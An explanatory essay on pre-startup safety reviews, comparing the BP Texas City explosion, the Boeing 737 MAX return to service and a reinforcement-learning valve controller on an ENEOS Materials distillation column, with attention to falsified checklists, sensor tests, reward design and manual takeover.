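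The Board also asked for an independent study of the Institute plant's control rooms, covering the screens, operator fatigue, and familiarity and training with the control systems. According to the Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* on the study, Bayer commissioned one and reported that it had resolved all the findings, and the Board accepted this in April 2013. The Board also accepted Bayer's improvements to the air monitors at the plant's boundary (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2013).

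The Board also asked OSHA and EPA to inspect the whole site together. Neither agency did so as the Board had intended, but Bayer had removed the regulated chemicals by then, and the Board closed both requests as no longer applicable in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013).

OSHA cited Bayer in 2005 for poor hazard analyses. Bayer certified that it had corrected the problems, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that some of the corrections were inadequate. The Board therefore recommended that OSHA's inspection programme for chemical plants check whether companies had made the corrections they certified. The Board closed that recommendation as acceptable.

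The Board's most ambitious proposal was for the Kanawha-Charleston Health Department to set up a local programme, paid for by the plants, with the power to enter them, audit them and demand changes to their safety plans. The department was interested at first but could not get the authority it needed from the state, and West Virginia's governor did not answer the Board's letter. The Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2021) records that it closed the recommendation in October 2021 as "Unacceptable Action/No Response Received". On the same day, it closed a companion request to the state's environmental department as no longer applicable (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2021).

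## The restart without a review at BP Texas City (2005)

Bayer replaced a control system and a vessel before its startup in 2008, so US law clearly required a review. Three years earlier, BP restarted a distillation tower at its refinery in Texas City, Texas, after a month of maintenance. It had installed no new vessel or control system, and nobody held a review. On March 23, 2005, operators overfilled the tower, flammable liquid spouted from a vent stack, and the vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). All 15 were contractors who were in or near temporary office trailers beside the unit and were not needed for the startup.

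### A policy that nobody applied

The tower, called the raffinate splitter, separated a mixture of hydrocarbons into a lighter and a heavier product. BP shut it down on February 21, drained it, steamed it out and opened it for maintenance.

The refinery had a draft policy for such cases, still labeled "For Comment", which it had applied for two years. The policy required a formal PSSR before any startup that followed a turnaround, and defined a turnaround as any shutdown in which staff stopped the feed and prepared or opened equipment for maintenance. The work on the splitter fitted that definition, but the process safety coordinator for that part of the site did not know that the policy covered this startup.

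The policy required a technical team led by the operations superintendent to check the unit's procedures, training, alarms, equipment and instrument calibration. The team also had to confirm that the crew had gone over the startup procedure and that everyone not needed for the startup had left the unit and neighbouring units. Senior managers, including the refinery's operations manager and process safety manager, then had to sign the checklists and authorise the startup.

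OSHA's narrower trigger did not apply, because opening a tower for maintenance and closing it again does not change the plant's process safety information. The Board's list of the parts of the rule that applied to the disaster included hazard analysis, process safety information, management of change and equipment upkeep, but not the PSSR.

The rule does require written procedures for startup after a turnaround, and the Board noted that these are binding, although BP called its own document "a guide". Under BP's procedure, staff had to finish the maintenance and check the instruments, alarms and valves before any hydrocarbons entered the tower. Without a PSSR, this procedure was the only formal check on the restart, and the people who filled it in were the same people trying to start the unit.

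### What reviewers would have found

Operators had already reported several of the faults. They had told supervisors that the level transmitter, the instrument that showed the control room how much liquid was in the tower, gave inaccurate readings and needed calibration. Technicians could not repair it while the unit ran because the valves meant to isolate it from the process leaked. BP replaced those valves during the turnaround, but supervisors then decided too little time remained to repair the transmitter and planned to do it after the startup.

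The tower also had a sight glass, a window that showed the liquid level to anyone standing beside the tower. Dark residue had made the glass unreadable for several years. Technicians also needed the glass to check the transmitter's calibration.

A valve for venting pressure during startup did not move when operators tested it on February 26 and again on March 22. They told a frontline supervisor, who wrote no repair order and later signed the line in the startup procedure stating that all control valves had passed their tests. The Board concluded that this valve did not directly contribute to the overfilling. But BP's procedures should have prevented a startup with the valve in that state.

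On March 22, instrument technicians began checking the critical alarms. A supervisor told them to stop because the unit was starting up and there was no time. They had tested only some of the alarms, but the supervisor initialled the check as complete. Don Holmstrom, the lead investigator, said in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Preliminary Findings in BP Texas City Refinery Accident* (2005) that managers had "signed off on the instrument tests as if they had been done".

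Two more steps required adequate staffing and the correction of any unsafe conditions. A trainee initialled both on his supervisor's instructions and later acknowledged that he had signed off many startup tasks without knowing whether anyone had done them. Staffing fell short of BP's own standard, a 2001 company analysis that called for two people at the control board during a planned startup. On March 23 one operator ran three units alone, after working 12-hour shifts for 29 consecutive days. The only supervisor on duty with experience of the unit left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and nobody with that experience replaced him.

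### How the tower filled unseen

The tower was 170 feet tall, but the transmitter measured the liquid level only between about 4 feet, which read as 0 percent, and 9 feet, which read as 100 percent. One alarm was set to sound at 72 percent. A second, on a separate switch, should have sounded at about 78 percent, or 7.9 feet.

The night shift began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. The first alarm sounded at 3:09 and stayed on until the explosion. Worn and misaligned parts had jammed the second alarm, so it never sounded, and nobody noticed. The night operator stopped filling the tower at a reading of 99 percent, when it already held about 13 feet of liquid.

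The day shift resumed the startup at 9:51 a.m. The board operator had closed the valve that let heavy product out of the bottom of the tower, because he understood from a hurried conversation that the product had nowhere to go. For the next three hours, liquid flowed in and almost none flowed out. The Board later calculated the true levels:

| Time | Level shown | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| End of night filling | 99% (8.95 ft) | 13 ft |
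| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (8.65 ft) | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (8.4 ft) | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (8 ft) | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (7.9 ft) | 158 ft |

The transmitter measured the level by the liquid's buoyant force on a cylinder. Once liquid covered the cylinder completely, the reading depended only on the liquid's density. The furnace was heating the liquid and making it less dense, so the reading fell even as the level rose. Technicians had also calibrated the transmitter for a liquid of the wrong density because the data sheet was out of date.

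The board operator expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up, so the reading looked right to him. The second alarm had not sounded, which seemed to confirm it. He knew the sight glass was unreadable and did not send anyone to look.

He could still have found the problem by comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out. About 20,000 barrels a day were entering, or roughly 110,000 gallons over three hours, and the tower held 154,800 gallons when full. A faulty meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving, but even at that rate, the tower would have gained more than half its volume in liquid. The control system showed the two flows on different screens and did not calculate the difference, and the procedure did not tell operators to calculate it.

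Operators finally began to draw liquid off at 12:59 p.m. By then the heat was expanding the liquid, and at 1:14 it spilled over the top into a pipe leading down to the relief valves. The valves opened for about six minutes and sent some 52,000 gallons into a drum whose stack was open to the air. The most likely source of ignition was a diesel pickup idling about 25 feet away.

Repairing the instruments might not have prevented this. In 15 of the 19 startups between April 2000 and March 2005, the liquid rose above the transmitter's range. Operators overfilled the tower on purpose, because a sudden drop in level could cut the flow to the furnace and damage its tubes. A working transmitter would have kept reading near 100 percent, and a working second alarm would have sounded during the night, but this crew was used to starting up with an alarm on. The repairs would, however, have removed the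 falling reading and the second alarm's silence, which together led the operator to believe that the level was coming down.

Enforcing the requirement to clear the area would have been more certain to save lives. If managers had done so, the trailers would have been empty, and the same explosion would probably have killed few people or none. The four confirmations OSHA requires do not include checking that the area is clear, so a review that covered only the legal minimum could have left the contractors in the trailers.

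### Does an unchanged system need a review?

There is a reasonable case for the narrow legal trigger. If nothing in the design has changed, the hazard analysis still applies and the operators know the plant. Reviewing every restart takes time, and people who often repeat the same review may stop paying attention.

This argument is weak because a plant's condition can get worse while its design stays the same. At Texas City the drawings still showed a level transmitter, two high-level alarms and a sight glass, but only the first alarm worked as intended, and operators routinely ignored it. BP had also put ten trailers next to the unit since the previous autumn, nine of them without any management of change review.

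The startup procedure also omitted older changes. BP had lowered the pressure at which the relief valves opened from 70 pounds per square inch to about 40, and had changed how operators ran a drum connected to the tower. Managers still certified the procedure every year as up to date. BP should have caught these gaps through management of change when they arose, but a review before the restart would have given it another chance to find them.

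The refinery had already had a warning about restarting with known faults. Towards the end of an earlier turnaround on another unit, staff found that a pipe had worn thin and did not repair it. The pipe ruptured after the restart, and the resulting fire in March 2004 caused $30 million in damage.

BP's draft policy was a sensible compromise because it required a review after workers opened equipment, whether or not the design had changed. It would exempt a unit that tripped and restarted an hour later but cover one that workers had drained, opened and reassembled. Startup is dangerous enough to justify that delay. The policy would not cover a short stop with a broken instrument, so a known fault in a safety-critical device should also trigger a review. OSHA's rule on deficient equipment lets the employer judge whether a repair can wait, and at Texas City supervisors made that judgement with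 the schedule in mind.

### What a signature on a checklist proves

BP staff falsely filled in the checklist they already had, and they might well have treated a PSSR form the same way. The Board found that this habit went well beyond one shift. Maintenance staff could close a job in the refinery's software without having done the work. The team that assessed the first trailer had no training in the required analysis of explosion risk, so it attached a floor plan instead. Bayer's reviewers in 2008 marked unfinished equipment checks as complete on a PSSR form.

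Requiring senior signatures is not a complete safeguard either, because the managers who would have signed were under pressure to cut costs, and the superintendent who would have led the review team was responsible for running the unit. BP's own team investigating the 2004 fire found an "intimidation to meet schedule and budget".

Even so, the draft policy would have made a false sign-off much harder, because a review team would have had to agree to it, whereas a supervisor or trainee could make each false entry in the startup procedure alone. Operators had seen that the valve did not move, and technicians knew they had not finished the alarm checks, so any reviewer who asked them could have learned the truth in a few minutes.

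The need for authorisation might have stopped the startup more simply, by prompting a conversation about where to store the splitter's product. The refinery's shift directors discussed the splitter at a meeting on the morning of the explosion. The shift director told investigators that the meeting ended with the understanding that the splitter would not start, because the storage tanks for its product were believed to be full. Nobody told the crew, who already had liquid in the tower from the night before. No manager above the frontline supervisors has acknowledged authorising the startup. If the crew had needed the operations manager's signature before the night shift began filling the tower, the problem with the tanks could have come up when someone asked him for it.

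Even an honest signature proves only that someone carried out the test, which may itself be a poor one. The drum that received the overflow had its own high-level alarm, which technicians usually tested by pushing its float up with a rod. The alarm sounded, so they could truthfully record a pass. But the float was corroded and had a hole in it, and on March 23 the alarm stayed silent as the drum filled and overflowed. The Board thought that a working alarm might have given operators time to sound the evacuation signal. A tick on a form could not have exposed the bad test, but if technicians had also had to record how they tested the alarm, an engineer reading the form could have seen that they had not used liquid.

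## The return to service of the Boeing 737 MAX (2019 to 2021)

A sensor miscalibrated by a repair shop also contributed to the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, near Jakarta on October 29, 2018. Indonesian investigators could not establish that technicians had correctly done the installation test, which would have caught the error. All 189 people on board died. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board.

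The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, grounded the MAX three days later. Levin (2020), in *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*, called the 20-month grounding the longest of any jetliner in US history. According to *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020), Boeing had to change the design, airlines had to modify and test each aircraft, and pilots had to do new simulator training before the MAX could return to service.

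### How one sensor pushed the nose down

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and farther forward. When the aircraft nears a stall, in which the wings lose lift, these engines make the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. Boeing corrected this with a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so the pilot has to pull harder on the column.

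MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and took it from one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a falsely high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down when it didn't need to. One command could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but releasing the switches reset MCAS, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. Each command started from the stabilizer's current position, and after several of them the pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the column. The Lion Air flight recorder registered a pull of 103 pounds.

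The aircraft in the first crash had developed the same fault on its previous flight, but that crew switched off the stabilizer's motor and landed safely. Although the only evidence at that point was these two flights, one of which had crashed, the FAA concluded that an average crew with no warning could do the same. On November 7, 2018, it ordered crews to follow a revised procedure while Boeing worked on the software.

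### What Boeing changed

The new software compares both sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. Boeing chose a threshold wide enough to allow for normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage.

When the readings are closer than that, the software uses the median of the two readings and its own previous result. Suppose both sensors read 4 degrees and one then starts swinging between 1 and 7. The other reading and the previous result are both 4, so the median stays at 4. A steady error can still affect the result. If one sensor always reads 4 degrees too high and the true angle falls from 10 to 4, the readings are 4 and 8, the previous result is 10, and the software uses 8. A member of the public raised this weakness, and the FAA replied that it had tested the software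 with sensors up to 5.5 degrees apart and found it safe.

MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it resets only after the angle has fallen. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabilizer in total, so that pilots can always hold the aircraft level with the control column alone. Even if both sensors failed in the same way at once, MCAS would push the nose down only once, and the crew could overcome it.

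Another fix made the "AOA DISAGREE" message work on every MAX, as Boeing had intended. The message appears when the two angle-of-attack sensors differ widely. Boeing had mistakenly linked it to an optional gauge, so it worked only on aircraft with that gauge. Boeing did not discover the mistake until the MAX was in service.

The FAA's review also went beyond the causes of the crashes. Boeing and the FAA found that a rare fault in a flight control computer could move the stabilizer and leave the pilots little time to react, so Boeing made each of the two computers check the other's commands. They also found stabilizer wires too close together to meet a 2007 rule, and Boeing rerouted them in 12 areas of the aircraft. During Boeing's test flights of the new software, a warning light came on because the two computers were using different input data, and Boeing had to revise the software again.

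### Checks on the design and on each aircraft

The FAA approved the new design once for the whole fleet, but this could not confirm that each aircraft had the right software and an accurate sensor. The FAA therefore issued an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to fix an unsafe condition. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required work on every MAX certified before the grounding, and Boeing had to make the same changes to newer aircraft before delivery.

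| Item | Checked once | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Flight control software | The FAA reviewed and tested the design | Airlines installed it on each aircraft and verified the installation |
| Stabilizer wiring | The FAA approved the new routes | Airlines rerouted the wires on each aircraft |
| Angle-of-attack sensors | The FAA reviewed the test method | Airlines tested both sensors on each aircraft |
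| Emergency procedures | Regulators and airline crews tried them out | Airlines put them into each aircraft's flight manual |
| Training | Regulators evaluated the course | Every US airline pilot completed it before flying the MAX |
| Readiness flight | None | Airlines flew each aircraft before returning it to service |

For the sensor test, technicians use a fixture to hold the sensor's vane at known angles and check the reading at each one. In November 2018, investigators from Boeing and the US National Transportation Safety Board showed that this kind of test works by fitting a MAX with a sensor that was deliberately wrong by about 33 degrees. With the vane at zero, the display showed minus 31.9 degrees, far outside the permitted 5 degrees either way. BP's technicians had never tested their overflow alarm in a comparable way.

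Some commenters wanted airlines to repeat the sensor test regularly. The FAA refused, because crews look at the sensors before each flight, monitors check their electrical circuits, and the new software compares their readings in the air. These checks would catch a broken vane or a large error, but a small misalignment might show up only as a slight difference between the two pilots' instruments, so there was a fair case for repeating the test occasionally. The FAA did approve a new maintenance task that tests the MCAS signal every 6,000 flight hours.

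The FAA also shortened the list of equipment that may be out of order at takeoff. Airlines had been allowed to fly the MAX with only one working flight control computer. Both must now work so that each can check the other.

The FAA lifted the grounding on November 18, 2020, but the fleet could not resume flying immediately. The FAA (2020) specified in the order that the change would take effect for US-registered aircraft only when the directive was published, which happened two days later. The FAA also had to approve each US airline's revised training programme, according to AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020). In its timeline of the return to service, the FAA (2020) announced that its own staff would review in person each aircraft built since the grounding and issue its certificate. Boeing planned a round-the-clock "war room" to follow every MAX flight, according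 to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. ends Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes*.

### Why pilots had to return to the simulator

In March 2019, the FAA board that sets pilot training tried an early version of the revised software. Its members flew stalls, steep banks and escape manoeuvres in simulators of the MAX and the older 737, with MCAS working and switched off. They found no difference in handling, so they provisionally decided that pilots needed only ground training, not simulator training.

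That comparison could show whether the two aircraft flew alike, but not whether an ordinary crew would recognise a false sensor reading while several alarms went off at once. The board had also made its decision on the condition that the software would not change, but Boeing later changed it several times.

The FAA evaluated the training again in September 2020 at London's Gatwick Airport, together with the regulators of Canada, Brazil and the European Union. The four regulators brought their own pilots and airline pilots whose experience ranged "from high to low". The regulators concluded that pilots needed both ground and simulator training. In the simulator, each pilot has to recover from a stall or near-stall with MCAS active, turn the stabilizer by hand after a runaway, and deal with a false angle reading on takeoff. By contrast, Bayer had let its methomyl operators decide how much practice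 they needed.

An independent panel that advised the FAA noted that Boeing had proposed a one-time simulator session partly because the MAX had been out of service for more than a year. The US Department of Energy likewise requires a readiness review after a long shutdown.

Airline crews had also taken part in earlier simulator tests of the design. Boeing and the FAA used four crews, three American and one foreign, each with a captain and a first officer. They chose seven failures that crews would find hard to detect or manage, including a vane that broke off during takeoff and a sensor error too small to disable MCAS. Each crew faced at least four of these failures without instructions on what to do. European and Canadian specialists observed the tests.

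Using ordinary airline pilots was an improvement on relying only on test pilots, but four crews are too few to give a good estimate of how often crews will mishandle a failure. If half of all crews would mishandle a particular failure, four crews chosen at random would still all handle it correctly 1 time in 16. A test this small is still good at exposing confusing checklists.

The stronger evidence for safety is that the new design depends much less on the crew. Before the crashes, pilots had to respond to a false MCAS command quickly and in a particular way. The FAA now required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure. Boeing objected to the wording, saying that every emergency requires some timeliness, but the FAA kept it.

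### Who reviewed the FAA's work

During the original certification, the FAA had delegated some decisions to a unit of Boeing employees acting on its behalf. For the return to service, it made every decision itself on whether the MCAS changes met the rules. More than 40 of its staff worked full-time on the review, which took more than 60,000 hours. Boeing still produced most of the evidence. The FAA conducted about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's.

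The independent panel, called the Technical Advisory Board, checked both Boeing's redesign and the FAA's work on it. Its members came from NASA, the US Air Force and a Department of Transportation research centre, along with FAA specialists who had not worked on the original certification. The panel was much more independent than IEC 61511 requires assessment teams to be. It set 11 tasks that Boeing or the FAA had to complete before the MAX could fly. One was a fuller analysis of how the stabilizer and MCAS interacted with the spoilers, the wing panels that reduce lift. The panel accepted the results of all 11.

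Foreign regulators reviewed the same data from Boeing but could reach their own decisions. They disagreed with the FAA most visibly about the stick shaker, a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall. A failed angle-of-attack sensor can set it off falsely and keep it going. Several regulators suggested letting pilots silence it by pulling its circuit breaker.

The FAA tried this with six pilots in 42 simulator tests. All of them eventually reached the breaker, but not with seat belts and shoulder harnesses properly fastened, and one had to leave his seat. In one case, pulling the wrong breaker stopped the shaking but created other hazards that were hard to notice. The FAA judged the false alarm a distraction that did not affect control of the aircraft, and did not include pulling the breaker in its procedure.

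Unlike the FAA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) let crews pull the circuit breaker to silence the stick shaker. Its proposed directive, EASA (2020), added coloured caps to make the right breaker easier to find, and the Albanian Civil Aviation Authority (2021) adopted the same requirement in nearly identical words. The caps reduce the risk of pulling the wrong breaker but do not make the right one easier to reach. Pilots' unions and Ethiopian Airlines had also asked the FAA for a way to silence the shaker. EASA cleared the MAX in January 2021, two months after the FAA.

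### Objections from families, pilots and Congress

The FAA received about 230 comments on its draft directive. The British Airline Pilots Association and the families of those who died on Flight 302 argued that the aircraft needed at least three sources for the angle of attack. With only two, the software can detect that the sensors disagree but cannot identify the faulty one, whereas a third would let it reject the faulty reading by majority and keep working.

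The FAA replied that MCAS did not need to keep working, because the MAX can fly and land safely without it. Boeing had to include MCAS to meet the rules, but those rules set different requirements for an aircraft in full working order and one with a fault. The column must have the required feel when everything is working, but after a failure the aircraft need only be able to continue flying and land safely, as a twin-engine aircraft must be able to do on one engine.

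That answers the objection for MCAS. A third source could also have helped with the other effects of a bad sensor, such as the false stick shaker and conflicting airspeed readings, which helped overload the crews in both accidents. The FAA did not consider the existing air data system part of the unsafe condition it was correcting, and relied on the new procedures and training instead.

Some commenters also wanted a light or voice alert when MCAS was acting. The FAA answered that pilots can already see and hear the trim wheels turning beside them, and that another alert could distract them during a possible stall. After considering all the comments, it made only minor corrections to two checklists.

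Congressional critics concentrated on how the aircraft had originally been approved. *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, a paper on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, classed six of the seven problems on the FAA's list as breaches of the design rules in the original MAX. In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General also found weaknesses in the original certification. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House transportation committee, said he remained "seriously concerned" that Boeing had been able to put "a fatally flawed aircraft into service", The Columbian reported. The FAA accepted all 14 of the Inspector General's recommendations, and Boeing said it had already acted on several, according to Insurance Journal (2021).

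In December 2020, staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported whistleblowers' allegations that Boeing employees had coached test pilots during a return-to-service simulator test of how fast pilots react to a runaway stabilizer. The FAA called the allegations unsubstantiated and stood by its review. If they were true, the reaction times from that test would be of little use as evidence. The case for the new software would be weakened less, because it no longer depends on pilots reacting quickly.

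The watchdog later examined the FAA's response to the crashes and the return to service. It found that the FAA's actions after the accidents were consistent with its own risk assessment process, HSToday reported. However, the guidance for that process was a decade old, and the FAA lacked quantifiable data on human factors, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. The FAA agreed with all seven of the watchdog's recommendations. The National Academy of Sciences also found gaps in the FAA's method for estimating the risk from aircraft already in service, including too little training and expertise among the staff who apply it, according to Flying's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*.

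### The electrical fault of April 2021

In April 2021, less than five months after the FAA lifted the grounding, Boeing told 16 airlines to stop flying some of their MAXs. Part of the electrical power system might have lacked a proper electrical ground, a reliable path for stray current into the airframe. The problem affected about 100 aircraft, and the FAA ordered airlines to repair them before they flew again. The fault was unrelated to MCAS. Boeing traced it to a change in how it built the aircraft.

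The return-to-service review was not designed to find faults in electrical grounding. It started with the two crashes and went on to cover the stabilizer, the flight control computers and their wiring. The test required on each aircraft covered the angle-of-attack sensors. A readiness flight would probably not reveal bad grounding, because equipment can run normally without a good ground until something else fails. Even an inspector examining a new aircraft in person could miss the fault without measuring electrical resistance at the right spot.

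The inspector would have had a reason to measure there if Boeing had supplied a list of every production change since the last aircraft the FAA accepted, including changes it considered too small to affect the design. Without that list, a new way of attaching a panel can be mistaken for a replacement in kind, even if the old fasteners also carried current to the airframe.

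## A learned controller on a distillation column at ENEOS Materials (2022 onward)

Since 2022, a controller that learns by trial and error has set two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, at a plant that makes an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, supplied the controller. The chemical company JSR owned the plant until April 2022, when it sold the business that became ENEOS Materials. Engineers can't review a controller like this the way the FAA could review Boeing's revised MCAS software. Boeing could describe that software in a few rules, and the FAA could test each one, but nobody writes down a learned controller's responses in advance.

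Most of the public information about the project comes from the companies, through press releases, a customer case study, a trade article by a Yokogawa vice president, and a conference report that Yokogawa sponsored. Yokogawa (2022) cites two technical papers in its announcement of the first field test, but both are about making vinyl acetate, a different chemical, and appeared before this project began in August 2020. The figures for the controller's performance at Yokkaichi therefore come from the companies.

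### The work operators did by hand

The column separates butadiene from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. It runs on steam and on waste heat from other processes, which is cheaper but variable. Operators had to use as little steam as possible while keeping the liquid in the column at a steady level, because swings could spoil the product. Rain or a sudden change in air temperature could upset the balance.

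The plant had tried two standard kinds of automatic control. A PID controller moves a valve according to the gap between a measurement and its target, how long the gap has lasted and how fast it is changing. Advanced process control uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will behave and adjusts the PID controllers' targets. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that neither could control this column, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that the company had not wanted to replace automatic control where it already worked well.

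### What the controller learns from

Yokogawa's controller uses reinforcement learning. At each step the software reads the state of the process, chooses an action and receives a score, called the reward. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that links states to actions, so as to maximise the expected total of future rewards:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The later terms are needed because a valve movement that saves steam now may upset the level an hour later.

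At Yokkaichi, the controller sets the two valves to maintain product quality, keep the level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. The companies' press releases and case study do not list the sensors the controller uses, identify the valves or give the reward formula. The missing formula matters most, because Takamitsu Matsubara, whose institute developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, calls the design of the reward "the key to reinforcement learning" in Yokogawa's announcement (2023).

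The Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), prepared for the Japanese government, gives a more technical description of a Yokogawa and JSR case on optimising operation, very likely this project. Its format covers how each system learns and what quality it must reach. But it dates from ten months before the field test, so it can't include the finished controller's performance on the column.

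A reviewer would want the reward formula because a penalty can discourage a bad action without ruling it out. In an invented example, the controller earns 1 point for each tonne of steam saved and loses 0.1 points for each percentage point by which the level leaves its permitted band. A movement that saves 1 tonne and pushes the level 8 points outside the band scores 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so training favours it over doing nothing. Doubling the penalty lowers the score to −0.6, but a movement that saves 2 tonnes with the same deviation still earns 0.4. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes absolute limits, or hard constraints, as a major unsolved challenge in process control, so engineers usually enforce them outside the learned software.

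### Checking a simulator against the plant

The controller learned on a simulator, where its mistakes could not harm the plant. It needed about 30 learning trials, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, the Chemical Processing article by the Yokogawa vice president. Yokogawa's 2022 announcement says the simulator was based on the plant's design information, while Control Global reports that the team built it from actual plant data. Both may be true, because engineers often start from the drawings and then tune the model to match measurements. The tuning matters because the drawings don't show how the column has aged.

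To check a simulator, engineers feed it the recorded inputs from a past period and compare its predicted levels with the gauge readings. The error they see depends heavily on how long the simulator runs before they reset it to the recorded level. Suppose three times the column's liquid capacity flows through the bottom every hour, and the simulator puts the outflow 1 percent too low. Its predicted level then drifts upward by 3 percentage points an hour. Engineers who reset it every 15 minutes never see an error above 0.75 points, but if they let it run freely from the target level, the prediction leaves a band of plus or minus 5 points after an hour and 40 minutes.

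A real controller reads the actual level and can correct for some of this error. But it learned in the simulator how far to move the valves, so a reviewer should ask for the results of the longer test. The companies' public accounts don't include a figure for how closely the simulator matched the column.

They do describe checks on the controller itself. Engineers ran it against past operating data to see whether it was stable and how it responded to problems. They then gave it live data and asked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. Past data can't fully show how the controller would perform, because they record only what followed from the valve settings the operators chose. Plant staff say in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that the controller sometimes moves the valves in ways people would never think of, and the records contain no evidence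 of what those movements would do.

Yokogawa's newer method may have the same weakness. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes a workflow in which software builds the simulator from two years of a plant's records. Such a simulator can include the effects of ageing, but the records contain little information about conditions the plant never entered.

### From advice to direct control

The next phase supplied some of the missing evidence. For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. This tested the accepted recommendations on the real column, but not the ones operators refused, which probably included the strangest.

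The controller then operated the valves directly from January 17 to February 21, 2022. The plant had aimed for at least 30 days entirely under the controller, which ran for 35 days (840 hours), until the annual maintenance shutdown. The companies report no manual takeovers and no product outside specification. They officially adopted the controller in March 2023, after nearly a year of further testing in which air temperatures varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa says the controller used 40 percent less steam than operators had previously used to maintain the level.

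Thirty-five days is a short time to look for rare failures. If operators need to take over at a steady average rate of λ times an hour, the chance of no takeover in 840 hours is e^(−840λ), which falls to 5 percent when λ is about 3/840, or one takeover every 280 hours. The clean run therefore can't rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a need for a takeover every 12 days. Sakura said in 2026 that the controller had worked for more than four years without problems related to the model. If it ran almost continuously, the same calculation gives about 16 months instead of 12 days. That is much better evidence of everyday reliability, but it is still little help in estimating the risk of an accident that might happen once in a thousand years.

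During the 35 days, several operators called a member of the production team to ask whether they could stop the AI. Its unfamiliar valve movements made them nervous. Stopping it would have ended the run the companies were trying to complete. A startup procedure should state that the operator on duty may disconnect the controller without asking anyone, and a reviewer can check whether the operators know this.

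### Which startup checks are on the public record

| Check | What the companies report | What their public accounts leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's match to the plant | Engineers tested the controller on past and live data | The simulator's errors and the conditions tested |
| Limits on the controller's output | Fixed rules limited its actions | The limits, and whether they covered combinations of valve settings |
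| Existing safety systems | Alarms and interlocks stayed active, and plant staff checked the connections to them | Any new hazard analysis or independent assessment |
| Return to manual control | Operators could stop the AI, and the plant had planned responses to a malfunction | Any timed test of the handover |
| Operator training | Operators reviewed recommendations for six months | Formal training, or practice in taking over after a failure |

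The controller can move both valves at once, which plant staff say a person cannot do, so the fixed limits deserve a closer look. Suppose each valve is limited to between 20 and 60 percent open. Two settings within that range could each be acceptable alone but together slowly flood or drain the column. Reviewers could run the four combinations of extreme settings in the simulator and measure how long operators would have before an interlock tripped.

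Leaving the old safety systems in place was the soundest part of the design. Sakura said that the AI "was never the only safety barrier". This fits the Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), which distinguish the learned software from an external mechanism that corrects its output and from safety systems that work independently of it. But engineers chose the existing interlocks for a column that people adjusted every 15 minutes. Someone needed to confirm that those interlocks would still act in time if the software made several wrong adjustments before an operator next looked at the screen.

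JSR, the plant's owner, evaluated the controller's safety. Its production technology chief had served with Yokogawa's project leader on the committee that drew up the ministries' guidelines. Their experience probably improved the project, but it meant the people with the most relevant expertise had a stake in its success. IEC 61511 would have required an independent assessor only if the work changed the safety instrumented system. US law might not have required a PSSR either, because the work may not have changed the plant's process safety information.

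Returning to manual control takes practice. Plant staff said they could "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation", which on this column meant adjusting the valves by hand. Operators who did this every 15 minutes in 2021 were well prepared to take over in 2022, but someone hired since then may never have done it for a full shift. Operators could practise on a simulator good enough to train the controller, and a short exercise before each restart would show whether they can still run the column themselves.

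### The restart after maintenance

The companies' accounts conflict on whether the control model changed after the 2022 shutdown. The March 2023 announcement says that workers modified the plant during routine maintenance and that "the same AI control model could remain in use". The case study says that a new, more stable version of the model began operation in April 2022. The announcement might refer to a later shutdown, although it mentions only one, or it might mean that the old model would still have worked.

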